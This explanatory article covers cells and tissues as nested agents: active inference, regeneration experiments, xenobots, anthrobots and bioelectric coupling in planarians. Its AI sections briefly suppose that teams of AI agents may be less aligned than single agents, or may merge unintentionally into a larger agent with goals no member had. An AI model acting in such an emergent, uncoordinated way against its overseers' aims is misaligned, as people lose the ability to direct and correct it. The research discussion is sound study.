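# Cells, Tissues and Organisms as Nested Agents, and What They Suggest for Aligning Collectives of AI Agents

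## The idea of agents made of agents

A human body contains trillions of cells, and each living cell senses its surroundings, responds to them and regulates its own chemistry. Some biologists and theorists therefore describe the body as a set of agents inside agents. Cells make up tissues and organs, which make up the organism, and the agents at each level have goals at their own scale. An "agent" here is a system that senses and acts, and so keeps some of its states near preferred values. The idea comes mainly from developmental biology, which studies how bodies take shape, and from theoretical neuroscience. More recently it has reached AI alignment, where researchers want to know how a large group of AI systems can serve the purposes of the group and of the people who run it.

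The standard example is the limb of a salamander. After amputation, skin grows over the wound, nerves grow into the new skin, and the skin releases molecules that attract other cells and make them divide. Connective tissue cells then migrate in from different sides of the stump and, as *Understanding positional cues in salamander limb regeneration* describes, exchange information about where they came from. Where neighbouring cells come from positions that were not adjacent, new cells fill in the positions between them until the pattern is complete and growth stops. A cut through the upper arm yields an elbow, a forearm and a hand, while a cut at the wrist yields only a hand. *The relationship between growth and pattern formation* notes one exception, a cut at the base of the digits, after which the animal may grow too many digits or too few.

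No cell in the stump contains a plan of the arm that it could consult. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023) Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, remarks that no individual cell knows what a finger is, or how many a salamander should have. Yet the tissue reliably arrives at the right number and stays there. Levin and his collaborators conclude that the goal belongs to the group of cells. Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, set out the resulting view, which comes down to three claims:

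1. Cells are agents. Each one regulates its own states, such as its acidity and energy supply, and works around obstacles to do so.
2. Cells that exchange signals form a larger agent, with goals that none of them has alone. The shape of a limb is such a goal.
3. Cancer is a failure of this coupling. A cell that loses its connection to its neighbours also loses access to the larger goal, and falls back on what single-celled organisms do: feed, move and divide.

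Evolutionary biologists usually explain the cooperation of cells in other terms, by the genes that the cells share and by mechanisms that suppress cheats.

*Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) extends this pattern to machines, proposing that AI should grow as they think nature does, by joining many modest intelligences into "nested intelligences", instead of by adding data and parameters to a single network. Lyons and his co-authors apply the idea to safety. They argue that alignment is a property of a whole system, so it makes no sense to ask whether one agent is aligned in isolation. If they are right, a designer who wants a safe team of AI agents should attend to the channels between the agents at least as much as to each agent's values.

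"Alignment" here means that what a part does matches the goals of the whole. Whether the whole serves human interests is a separate question, because a team of AI agents could agree completely on a goal that is bad for everyone else.

### Signals and set points

Nearly all the cells of a body carry the same genes. A muscle cell differs from a skin cell in its gene expression, meaning which genes it is currently using to make RNA and proteins. Other cells can change a cell's gene expression. Typically, one cell releases a molecule that binds to a receptor protein on another cell, starting a chain of reactions that switches some genes on and others off. The resulting proteins may include new signals that affect other cells in turn. Cells also affect each other mechanically, by pushing and pulling, and electrically. Every cell, not only a neuron, maintains a steady voltage across its membrane,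 called the resting potential. Many cells connect to their neighbours through gap junctions, protein channels that let ions and small molecules pass from one cell to the next. Levin considers this electrical route the main way cells join into a larger agent.

Homeostasis means keeping a quantity, such as body temperature, within a narrow range despite disturbances. The value to which the system returns is its set point, which can also be a pattern, such as an arrangement of tissues. According to Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, a homeostatic system needs ways to measure its present state, store the set point, and drive activity that reduces the difference between the two. A thermostat has all three. Levin proposes that such circuits are the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, the simplest version from which evolution built the rest.

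"Goal" here has a deliberately minimal meaning. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, stress that a system can have a goal without being aware of it, as long as it moves through some space of possibilities toward a preferred state. For a bacterium, the preferred state may be a certain concentration of sugar. For the cells of an amputated limb, it is the target morphology, the body shape that a group of cells builds, repairs and then stops changing. The present anatomy corresponds to the thermometer reading, and the missing hand is the error. Levin uses "cognitive light cone" to mean the size, in space and time, of the largest goal a system can pursue. A regenerating limb's light cone is vastly larger than a single cell's, which extends over micrometres and minutes.

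### Free energy and the edge of an agent

The thermostat is an example from control theory. Much of the writing on nested agents describes the same behaviour as a kind of statistical inference, using a vocabulary that Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed for the brain.

It begins with a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce an agent's observations. The model assigns a probability p(o, s) to every combination of an observation *o* and a hidden state *s*. In principle, one could use the model to work out p(s | o), the best possible belief about the hidden state given the observation, and p(o), the probability of that observation. The surprise, −log p(o), is large when the observation is improbable under the model.

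In practice neither is easy to get, because p(o) is a sum over every hidden state there could be. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a small model with 80 unknowns that can each take ten values. The sum then has 10^80 terms. So the agent works with an approximate belief q(s), and improves it by lowering a different quantity, the variational free energy:

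F = KL[q(s) || p(s | o)] − log p(o)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's belief is from the best possible one. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. The second term is the surprise, so free energy is never smaller than surprise and is therefore an upper bound on it. Surprise depends on p(o), which is hard to compute, but free energy can be computed without it. F equals the average, under q, of log q(s) − log p(o, s), which contains only the agent's belief and its model.

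An example with invented numbers shows how the two terms work. Suppose that a bacterium's model gives probability 0.9 to sugar-rich water and 0.1 to poor water, and that its sugar receptors are mostly empty with probability 0.2 in rich water and 0.8 in poor water. The bacterium then finds its receptors mostly empty. The model gave this a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the surprise is 1.35 (using natural logarithms). If the belief in rich water stays at 0.9, the divergence adds 0.12 and the free energy is 1.47. Revising the belief to the correct value, 0.69, removes the divergence and lowers the free energy to 1.35. No further change of belief can lower it, but the bacterium can also swim. If it reaches a place where its receptors fill up, it observes something its model gave a probability of 0.74, and the free energy falls to 0.30 once it updates its belief.

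According to active inference, perception lowers free energy by changing beliefs, and action lowers it by changing what there is to observe. The bacterium's preference for sugar appears in the example only as a prediction. Its model assigns a high probability to being in sugar-rich water, and action makes that prediction come true. Active inference represents set points in the same way, as states that the generative model makes probable. For planning ahead, the theory uses a related quantity, expected free energy, which scores a course of action by how well its likely outcomes match these preferences and how much uncertainty it would resolve.

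All this presupposes a line between the agent and the world. The theory draws it with a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside once those states are known. In symbols,

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. *Knowing one's place* (Friston, Levin and colleagues, 2015) gives the surface of a cell as an example, since events outside the cell can influence its interior only through the membrane. The definition is not tied to one scale, so theorists can look for one blanket around a cell and another around the tissue that contains it.

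The free-energy principle is the general claim that systems which persist can be described as minimising variational free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from the question of what things must do if they exist, where "things" are systems with a Markov boundary and a characteristic set of states to which they keep returning. The paper compares the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which is not enough by itself to work out how to throw a ball. On this account, the free-energy principle is mathematics that experiments cannot refute, and a testable theory requires committing to a particular generative model for a particular system.

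### AI agents and subagents

In AI, the word "agent" has a more practical meaning. It refers to a program built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text. The program receives a task, chooses an action such as running code or searching the web, reads the result, and repeats this loop until it judges the task finished. A multi-agent system contains several of these programs.

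By late 2026 such systems are ordinary products. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) describes the arrangement that both OpenAI and Anthropic now supply, in which a lead agent starts subagents, gives each one part of the task and combines their results. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger team, in which 1,000 agents shared a database and together reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

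A subagent is an agent that is part of a larger system we also treat as an agent. Usually it is one running instance of a model in a team. Some theorists use the word for agents within a single neural network. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for subagents of this kind and uses ideas from active inference to describe them.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool that takes a defined request and returns a defined result, but they struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. The cells in a salamander's stump are in the second situation, since no lead cell assigns the work.

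### How the idea developed

The idea begins with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which took shape in the 1940s. Its founders used feedback to explain purposive behaviour in a way that did not depend on what a system was made of. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, added the law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. According to the later good regulator theorem, whatever controls its environment must contain a model of it. Both strands of the present idea come from this work. Friston and his co-authors treat active inference as a way to make the cyberneticists' insights about models precise, and Levin takes his notion of a goal in part from Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist who helped found cybernetics.

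Friston introduced the free-energy principle about twenty years ago; de Vries cites papers from 2005 and 2009. It was originally a theory of the brain. *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems* (Badcock, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) recounts how theorists then extended it to single cells, plants, evolution and eventually the whole biosphere. Meanwhile, Levin was studying how the voltages of ordinary body cells influence the shape of embryos and regenerating animals.

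Friston and Levin combined the two lines of work in *Knowing one's place* (2015), written with Biswa Sengupta and Giovanni Pezzulo. They simulated eight identical cells, each with the same generative model of a simple body with a head, a trunk and a tail. Each cell reduced its free energy by moving and changing type. A follow-up, *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* (2022), extended this approach. Between the two papers, Levin developed the broader theory. His reading list in *Starter Pack* (Levin 2023) includes the 2019 paper that introduced the cognitive light cone, a 2020 essay with the philosopher Daniel Dennett on cells and tissues as "agents with agendas", and a 2021 paper on cancer as a problem in the scaling of the cellular self.

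Researchers extended the idea to AI in stages. Friston and his colleagues at the company VERSES first circulated their proposal for ecosystems of intelligence in 2022. In 2025, *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence* discussed what engineers could learn from cancer as a breakdown of collective intelligence, and *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* compared the subagents that may arise inside an AI system to organs that coordinate through bioelectric signals. Lyons and his co-authors also credit several 2025 and 2026 papers by Bennett with linking the bioelectric theory of cancer to alignment. Their own paper followed in April 2026, two months after Pezzulo and Levin derived five design principles for machine intelligence from biology.

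Other researchers reached the same problem without starting from cells. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue from tests on teams of AI agents that alignment "does not compose by default". *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) asks when it makes sense to treat a group of agents as one agent. The safety worry there is the reverse of cancer: several simple AI systems might join, without anybody intending it, into a larger agent with goals that none of them had.

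## Experiments in which groups of cells reach a body shape despite disruption

Biologists call development regulative when an embryo still forms a normal body after losing cells, gaining cells or having its parts rearranged. The opposite is mosaic development, in which substances the mother placed in the egg fix each early cell's fate, so an embryo that loses a cell also lacks whatever that cell would have become. *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins* (Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues, 2025) lists comb jellies, solitary sea squirts and tusk shells as examples of mosaic development.

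An undisturbed mosaic embryo can develop as reliably as a regulative one, so the fact that frog eggs dependably turn into frogs is not evidence that anything corrects errors. That evidence has to come from experiments in which cells reach the same outcome even after researchers change their starting point or block their usual route.

Even then, two explanations remain. The tissue may hold some record of the finished shape and act to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. Or each cell may respond only to its immediate surroundings, and the normal shape is the one at which those responses stop changing the tissue. The two explanations overlap somewhat, because the parts of a thermostat also follow local rules, and it is disputed whether either kind of system has a real goal. But they lead to different predictions. If cells follow only local rules, an experimenter should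 be able to arrange the tissue so that every cell's immediate surroundings are normal but the overall shape is wrong, and the wrong shape should then persist.

### Sea urchins from half an embryo

In 1891 the German embryologist Hans Driesch separated the cells of sea urchin embryos at the two-cell and four-cell stages. Each cell could develop into a complete but smaller larva. Textbooks have cited the result ever since, but few people have looked closely at how the separated cells develop into larvae.

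Suzuki and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Japanese species, *Hemicentrotus pulcherrimus*, and followed the halves alongside intact embryos. At first each half developed like half an embryo. When the intact embryos had 16 cells of three sizes, the halves had eight, with half the usual number of each size. The intact embryos then formed a blastula, a hollow ball of cells, while the halves spread into a flat plate, curled into a cup, and closed into a sphere. The halves did this without making extra cells, as each had about half as many as an intact embryo. Halves that kept the embryo's outer coat went through the same stages, so damage from removing the coat did not cause them.

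Closing the cup brought the future front of the animal up against the future back, so genes that mark the two ends were active almost side by side. Six hours later they were active at opposite poles again. The researchers had dyed the cells that normally form the front end, and in 79% of the halves these cells ended up in the side of the body instead. The back had mostly stayed where it was, and a new front had formed opposite it. Separating the two ends depended on Wnt signalling, which also sets up the front-to-back axis in intact embryos. With a Wnt inhibitor, 7 of 16 halves failed to separate the ends, while all 16 untreated halves succeeded.

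This is a very clear case of reaching the same end by a different route, and local rules explain much of it. Cells in the plate stick to each other along their sides, and contraction at their inner ends helps make them long and cone-shaped, so the plate curls into a cup. The free edges at the cup's rim then meet and stick. A drug that stops the contractile fibres from assembling left every half stuck as a cup. When the researchers reduced a protein of the adhesive junctions, only 8% of halves became spheres, against 82% of controls. Drugs against several major signalling pathways did not prevent the rounding. Suzuki and her co-authors conclude that the sphere results from cells "acting independently, yet coherently".

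The egg also supplies some of the embryo's organization. According to *The Maternal Maverick/GDF15-like TGF-β Ligand Panda Directs Dorsal-Ventral Axis Formation*, a graded substance from the mother directs where the back-to-belly axis will lie. When an embryo is cut in two, each half can keep part of the gradient, so it may inherit a usable direction for the axis instead of having to reconstruct one.

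Showing that the halves pursue a sphere in a stronger sense would require finding that they reach it by other means when adhesion or contraction fails. A few of the halves with weakened junctions did round up late, but an incomplete loss of the protein would explain that equally well. Larger embryos are harder to explain by adhesion alone, because a cell cannot detect that half the body is missing just from its adhesion to its neighbours. *Experimental duplication of bilaterian body axes in spider embryos* cites work in which researchers cut frog embryos of about 4,000 cells into left and right halves and obtained complete twins, and suggests that this ability depends on signals travelling over long distances.

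### The same tubule from fewer, larger cells

In the 1940s Gerhard Fankhauser studied salamanders with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets. More sets make larger cells, yet the animals and their organs stayed roughly the same size because they contained fewer cells. In *What determines cell size?* (Marshall, Young and colleagues, 2012), John Wallingford describes this effect in the tubules of the developing kidney. Five or six column-shaped cells surround the channel in a normal animal, which has two sets of chromosomes. In an animal with five sets, only two cells surrounded it, but they were flat and curved, so the tubule had a similar diameter.

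Levin gives this result more weight than Wallingford does. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* he puts the normal number at eight to ten cells, and reports that when the cells are large enough, a single one wraps around itself to form the channel. He emphasizes the change in mechanism. Several cells normally coordinate to build the tube, but one giant cell has to bend its own internal skeleton. The two accounts give different cell counts, but in both, the cells change shape while the channel stays roughly the same size.

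A chemical gradient might do the same job. *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* applies an idea from the British biologist Lewis Wolpert. If signalling molecules spread a fixed distance before they fade, they mark out a body part of fixed length, however large its cells are. The paper compares this to a football pitch, whose goalposts stay put whether the players are fat or thin. Nematode worms are an exception to Fankhauser's rule, because their cells arise through a fixed pattern of divisions.

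The compensation is also imperfect. *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* (2026) found that frogs with three sets of chromosomes have fewer, larger neurons, but their brains are still slightly larger than normal. It is not known whether the tissue senses the brain's size and adjusts cell division, or large cells simply divide less often.

An experimenter could test whether the kidney monitors the diameter of its tubules by stretching a finished tubule and waiting. The tubule would stay stretched if a gradient had acted only once, early in development, but would return to its original diameter if a system were monitoring it. A lasting gradient could also restore the diameter, so if the tubule recovered, the experimenter would need to measure the signal and the diameter separately.

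### Tadpoles that correct their faces

As a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and jaws move relative to each other. If each organ moved a set distance in a set direction, eyes that started in the wrong place would also end up in the wrong place.

Vandenberg and colleagues tested this in 2012 with the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. They reduced the function of a proton pump in embryos, which altered acidity, membrane voltage and gene expression, and produced tadpoles with a wide range of facial defects. Measurements of the same landmarks over time showed that many, but not all, of the defects shrank before metamorphosis, and the animals could become largely normal frogs. As Levin stresses in *Bioelectric networks*, the organs took unusual paths and moved different distances to get there, so they could not have been following a fixed list of movements.

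The finding extends beyond the proton pump. Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (*Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, 2019) deformed tadpole faces in four other ways and scored the cartilage from stage 45, about when tadpoles start to feed, to stage 49. No more than 10% of untreated tadpoles had malformed cartilage at any stage.

| Treatment | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
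|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine, which blocks dopamine receptors | over 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
| Reducing a gene needed for cartilage | about 80% malformed | 43% malformed |
| Ethanol | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| ICI 118,551, which acts on adrenaline receptors | over 90% severely malformed or missing | over 90% severely malformed or missing |

The thioridazine group also began with nostrils more than 10° out of position and ended within 3° of normal. But tadpoles exposed to ICI 118,551 never rebuilt their missing cartilage, so tadpoles at this age can evidently reshape existing parts but not replace missing ones.

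Pinet and colleagues describe cartilage changing "to reach a target morphology". Ordinary growth might produce much of the same effect, because untreated tadpoles also became more alike as they grew, so normal development already moves faces toward the average. Some animals with two misshapen eyes corrected only one, which suggests that each region adjusts to its own surroundings. But a drug that boosts dopamine signalling stopped the nostrils of deformed tadpoles from returning to their place, and also shifted the nostrils of tadpoles whose faces had been normal. This fits a system with a set point, which one would expect to use the same mechanism to maintain a face and to repair it.

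A later study from the same laboratory makes the set point look less general. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The thioridazine defects largely disappeared, but the ivermectin defects stayed or got worse. The lower jaw became more cramped in every ivermectin-treated animal, although the parts were present and only had to move. Ivermectin may have damaged the tadpoles' ability to correct defects as well as the face itself, since the treated tadpoles also had abnormal nerves. Surgery could settle this better than drugs. An experimenter could move an eye with the tissue around it, so that its immediate neighbours are all correct and only its place in the head is wrong. If the eye still returned to its normal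 place, local adjustment would be a poor explanation.

### A tail on the flank, and worms from fragments

In 1956 the embryologist N. Farinella-Ferruzza published a short paper, *The transformation of a tail into a limb after xenoplastic transplantation*. "Xenoplastic" means that the graft came from another species. Levin often cites the paper as showing that a tail grafted to the flank of an amphibian slowly takes on the structure of a limb, the appendage that normally grows nearer to that position. If the grafted tissue really did this, the finding is remarkable, because the tail was healthy and intact and only its position was wrong.

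However, the flank of a young amphibian readily grows limbs. In the 1920s Boris Balinsky grafted the rudiment of an ear onto the flank of newt embryos, and the host's own cells formed an extra leg. The supposed transformation of the grafted tail could likewise be a limb that grew from the host's cells while the tail shrank. Labelling the grafted cells would show whether the new limb's bones came from the tail, meaning it was remodelled, or from the flank, meaning it was replaced.

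Even a real transformation might need only local signals. *Positional Information Is Reprogrammed in Blastema Cells of the Regenerating Limb* reports grafts in the axolotl, a salamander. A blastema is the mound of cells that forms on a stump and grows into the new part. The researchers moved young blastemas from high on the limb to stumps cut lower down. When the graft included some of the old stump, five of six limbs grew a duplicate elbow and forearm. When the graft was blastema alone, none of six did, and the cells joined the ordinary tissues of their new location. Young regenerating cells therefore take their positional information from their surroundings, while mature tissue retains the information from its original location. A tail containing mature tissue should resist its new surroundings, so the 1956 result is more surprising and more worth repeating.

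Planarians, which are freshwater flatworms, provide much firmer evidence. If one is cut across the middle, the front piece grows a tail and the rear piece grows a head. In 1898 the American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan estimated that a fragment 1/279 the size of a worm could regenerate. Stem cells supply the new tissue, but the old tissue must also change. A fragment from the tail has no pharynx, the tube through which a planarian feeds, so it must make one in the middle of its existing body. It must then adjust its proportions to those of a much smaller worm.

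After a single cut, the cells on one side help to make a head and those on the other help to make a tail, even though they were neighbours a moment earlier and had nearly the same position in the body. Their position therefore cannot determine which one they make, so they must have some information about which way the rest of their fragment lies.

A gradient of Wnt signalling can determine where a planarian grows its head and tail. The signalling is strong toward the tail and weak toward the head, and when biologists suppress a key protein in this pathway, worms grow heads where their tails should be. A temporary treatment that permanently changed the worm's anatomy without altering its genes could challenge this account, which is why two-headed planarians matter so much to the electrical theory of body shape.

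### Xenobots

The ancestors of all these animals benefited from recovering after damage, so natural selection may have favoured the particular responses biologists observe. Levin and his collaborators have tried to avoid this problem by building living things whose overall form no ancestor had.

*A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers made the first of these organisms from frog cells. A computer started with random arrangements of passive and contracting blocks, simulated how far each one moved, and replaced the poor performers with altered copies of the good ones. It repeated the whole search 100 times. The researchers then selected a design that kept working when they added noise, and built it from skin and heart-muscle tissue, carving the shape by hand with forceps and a fine hot wire.

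They built six copies of the design and suppressed the cilia, the beating hairs that frog skin cells use to move fluid, so that only the heart muscle could drive them. Over 27 ten-minute trials, the copies moved in the direction that the simulation predicted. They travelled much less in 22 trials in which they were turned upside down, which shows that the design caused the movement. The experiment doesn't test whether cells seek a body shape, because the computer selected the shape and a person cut it.

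The researchers also report that the constructs kept their carved shape and closed up when cut. But they had rejected designs with small hollows because clumps of these cells tend to fill them in, as a sticky, contractile tissue should even without a target shape.

In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021), the group left out the carving, and frog cells formed spheres by themselves, grew cilia and swam. A later review, *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, reports that after a scalpel cut about halfway through the body, the wound closed and the sphere returned within 15 minutes, and none of the xenobots died. A sphere is the least informative shape to recover, because surface tension alone tends to produce it. A more informative experiment would be to cut a xenobot carved into an unusual shape. The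 tissue should become rounder after each cut if it heals by adhesion and contraction, but should restore its corners if it has stored the carved shape.

The best-known result came later that year in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021). Xenobots swam through a dish of loose frog cells and pushed them into piles, which developed into new xenobots that could do the same. The computer then searched for a parent shape that would replicate for more generations, and found one shaped like Pac-Man. According to the University of Vermont, its line continued to great-great-grandchildren.

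Calling this "replication" makes it sound more purposeful than it needs to be. Anything that moves about in a dish of loose particles will push some of them together. The simulated bodies in the 2020 work also gathered debris, though they had been selected only for travelling. Once frog embryo cells are in a pile, they stick together and grow cilia, as they would on a tadpole's skin. A stronger claim of purpose would need evidence that xenobots change how they push when a pile is too small to develop, and stop when it is large enough.

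The inventors of xenobots differ on what they have made. In a table in *Biological Robots* by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, Kriegman treats "xenobot" as a synonym for "reconfigurable organism", Levin defines it as a kind of proto-organism that frog cells form by default, and Blackiston avoids the word.

### Anthrobots

*Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (2023) showed that cells from the windpipes of adult human donors can also form moving bodies, so this ability is not peculiar to frogs or to embryos. That had been a possibility because xenobots were made from frog embryo cells, which are unusually adaptable. The human cells had spent between four and eight decades in a flat sheet. Without genetic changes, carving or a scaffold, a single cell in culture could multiply into a small swimming ball covered in cilia. The researchers call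 these balls anthrobots. They ranged from about 30 to 500 micrometres across and moved at 5 to 50 micrometres a second, some in tight loops and others in straight lines.

In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025) followed anthrobots from formation to death and found that they can repair themselves. The study also found that the cells' epigenetic age, an estimate of age from chemical marks on DNA, fell markedly when the cells assembled. Neither finding identifies a shape that the cells try to reach. In *AggreBots* (2025), researchers assembled cilia-driven constructs from separate tissue modules to design how the constructs move.

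The 2023 paper concludes that cells with an ordinary human genome can reach new anatomical and functional endpoints. This is a fair inference, and it counts against the idea that a genome specifies only one body. But cells show evidence of a set point only when they return to an old endpoint, and these reached a new one. Airway cells already stick together, divide and grow cilia, and a closed ball with cilia beating on the outside will swim without any instruction to do so. The wide range of sizes and paths also makes it hard to say what shape would count as an error. If anthrobots had a target, those that start from very different numbers of cells, or lose a large piece, should converge on the same size and pattern of cilia.

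### Where regulation fails

*Mechanisms of urodele limb regeneration* reports that salamanders and newts are the only four-limbed vertebrates that can regrow limbs throughout life. Adult mice and humans can regrow the tip of a finger or toe, but not a limb lost higher up, and most deep human wounds fill with scar tissue. Early human embryos can adjust after splitting to form identical twins, yet about one in 33 babies in the United States has a birth defect, according to a government figure that Jones and colleagues cite. Human faces generally keep the defects they formed with, unlike the faces of many treated tadpoles.

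The theory of target shapes needs a way to identify the target other than watching where the tissue ends up. Without one, its supporters can count every success as pursuit of the target and explain every failure by saying that the target is still there but the body lacks the means to reach it. That explanation may be true of a human arm, but if it is always available, no result could count against the theory.

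*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism about two millimetres long. In the 1950s Vance Tartar fused several of them at random angles, as Joseph Frankel describes in his essay for Marshall and colleagues. Six fused stentors did not recover a normal form. When Tartar then sliced their surface into tiny pieces, which made the disorder worse, the mass could rebuild itself into something close to a single normal cell, with two sets of structures. Frankel's explanation is that small pieces can rotate until they line up with their neighbours, whereas large blocks stay stuck in the wrong orientation. With 25 stentors, slicing restored only a rough version of the shape, without a working mouth.

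## Electrical signalling through gap junctions as the medium that joins cells

If a tissue stores a target shape, it should be possible to find the record and read it before the cells have built anything. Levin proposes that this record is the pattern of resting potentials across the tissue. In his theory, gap junctions join cells into an electrical network that can hold a voltage pattern for a long time, and the pattern guides what the cells build. Researchers can test this by looking for the pattern with dyes that glow according to a cell's voltage, altering it with drugs or added ion channels, and seeing whether the anatomy changes to match.

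### The voltage of a single cell

A cell membrane is mostly fat, which ions can barely cross, so it insulates the inside of the cell from the outside and can hold a separation of charge, as a capacitor does. Two kinds of protein let ions through. Pumps use energy to move ions against their natural direction of flow, and nearly all animal cells have one that moves sodium out and potassium in. Ion channels are pores that let particular ions flow back.

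Most resting cells have more open channels for potassium than for sodium. Potassium leaks out, taking positive charge with it, and the inside of the cell becomes negative. The negative charge pulls potassium back, and at some voltage, typically around −90 mV, as much potassium enters as leaves. This voltage is potassium's reversal potential. Each kind of ion has its own, and sodium's is positive. The cell's resting potential lies in between, closest to the reversal potential of whichever ion crosses most easily. In human cells it ranges from about −10 to −90 mV, according to *Electrospinning for Mimicking Bioelectric Microenvironment in Tissue Regeneration*. A cell is depolarised when its inside becomes less negative than usual, and hyperpolarised when it becomes more negative.

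### Cells joined by gap junctions

Because ions also flow through gap junctions, each cell's voltage depends on its neighbours too. A standard circuit equation describes this:

C dVᵢ/dt = −Σₖ gₖ (Vᵢ − Eₖ) − Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ (Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

Vᵢ is the voltage of cell i, t is time, and C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. For each kind of ion k, gₖ is the conductance of the open channels, or how easily the ion crosses the membrane, and Eₖ is the ion's reversal potential. Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the gap junctions between cell i and its neighbour j. The first sum moves the cell's voltage toward the value it would have alone, and the second moves it toward its neighbours' voltages.

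Take two cells with the same total leak conductance g, one of which rests at −70 mV when isolated and the other at −10 mV. After a gap junction of conductance G joins them, they settle where the currents cancel:

g(V₁ + 70) + G(V₁ − V₂) = 0
g(V₂ + 10) + G(V₂ − V₁) = 0

Adding the two lines shows that the voltages always sum to −80 mV. Subtracting them shows that the difference shrinks from 60 mV to 60g/(g + 2G). If G = g, the cells settle at −50 and −30 mV. If G = 10g, they settle near −41 and −39 mV and are almost one electrical unit.

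If the conductances are fixed, coupling can only average the voltages of connected cells. The network has a single steady state and returns to it after any disturbance, so it has a set point in the minimal sense but cannot acquire a different one. To store one of several patterns, the network needs channels that open or close depending on the voltage.

Suppose every cell has a leak of conductance g that alone would hold it at −70 mV, plus a second channel with conductance 3g and a reversal potential of +10 mV, which opens only above −40 mV. (The numbers are invented.) A cell at −70 mV stays there because the second channel is shut. A cell pushed above −40 mV opens the channel, rises to −10 mV and stays there after the push has ended. Identical cells can therefore hold different voltages. If a gap junction of conductance G = g joins one cell in each state, they settle at about −43 and −17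 mV, so they still differ. With G = 10g, the first cell rises past −40 mV, its channel opens, and both end at −10 mV.

The same model shows how a brief treatment could have a permanent effect. Both cells start at −70 mV and are strongly coupled. If something briefly pushes one of them to −35 mV, its neighbour pulls it back below −40 mV and the disturbance disappears. If a drug is blocking the junction at that moment, the same push sends the cell to −10 mV. When the drug washes out, the neighbour moves to −10 mV too.

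Levin and his collaborators have built many models on this principle. The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers* lists a 2021 paper on bistable "pattern memories" in planarians and a 2025 paper that pairs an evolutionary simulation with planarian regeneration. Simulations of this general kind can predict real voltage patterns. *Identification of Distinct, Quantitative Pattern Classes from Emergent Tissue-Scale hiPSC Bioelectric Properties* compared simulated patterns with microscope images of human stem-cell colonies. It then predicted the spatial features of mixed colonies, whose cells had different ion flows, and found those features in real colonies. This work shows that ordinary electrical components could store a body plan, but not that a worm's tissues have the right channels to do so.

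### From voltage to genes

A voltage pattern can affect anatomy only if cells respond to it. In the best-known route, certain channels open when a cell depolarises and let in calcium, which changes the activity of enzymes and of proteins that switch genes on and off. *Membrane potential drives the exit from pluripotency and cell fate commitment* links voltage to the fate of stem cells through calcium and mTOR, a protein that regulates growth.

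Changing a cell's voltage always moves some ion, which might have effects of its own. To separate these from the effects of voltage, *Genome‐wide analysis reveals conserved transcriptional responses downstream of resting potential change* depolarised frog embryos with each of two very different ion channels and looked for genes that responded to depolarisation itself. The study found similar responses in regenerating axolotls and in human cells. Some genes that respond to electrical changes encode ion channels, so a tissue's voltage can alter the set of channels that produces it.

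### Worms with two heads

The experiment that made this theory famous used the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. For *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. Within half an hour they put the trunks into water with 127 micromoles per litre of octanol, which blocks gap junctions. They renewed the solution daily for three days, then moved the trunks to spring water and examined them three weeks after the cut. About 25% had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the rest had irregular shapes without eyes. Trunks of this size do not grow two heads in plain water.

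The researchers then cut the worms again, with these results:

| Worms | Treatment after the new cut | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed | Water | 100 | All grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Water | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
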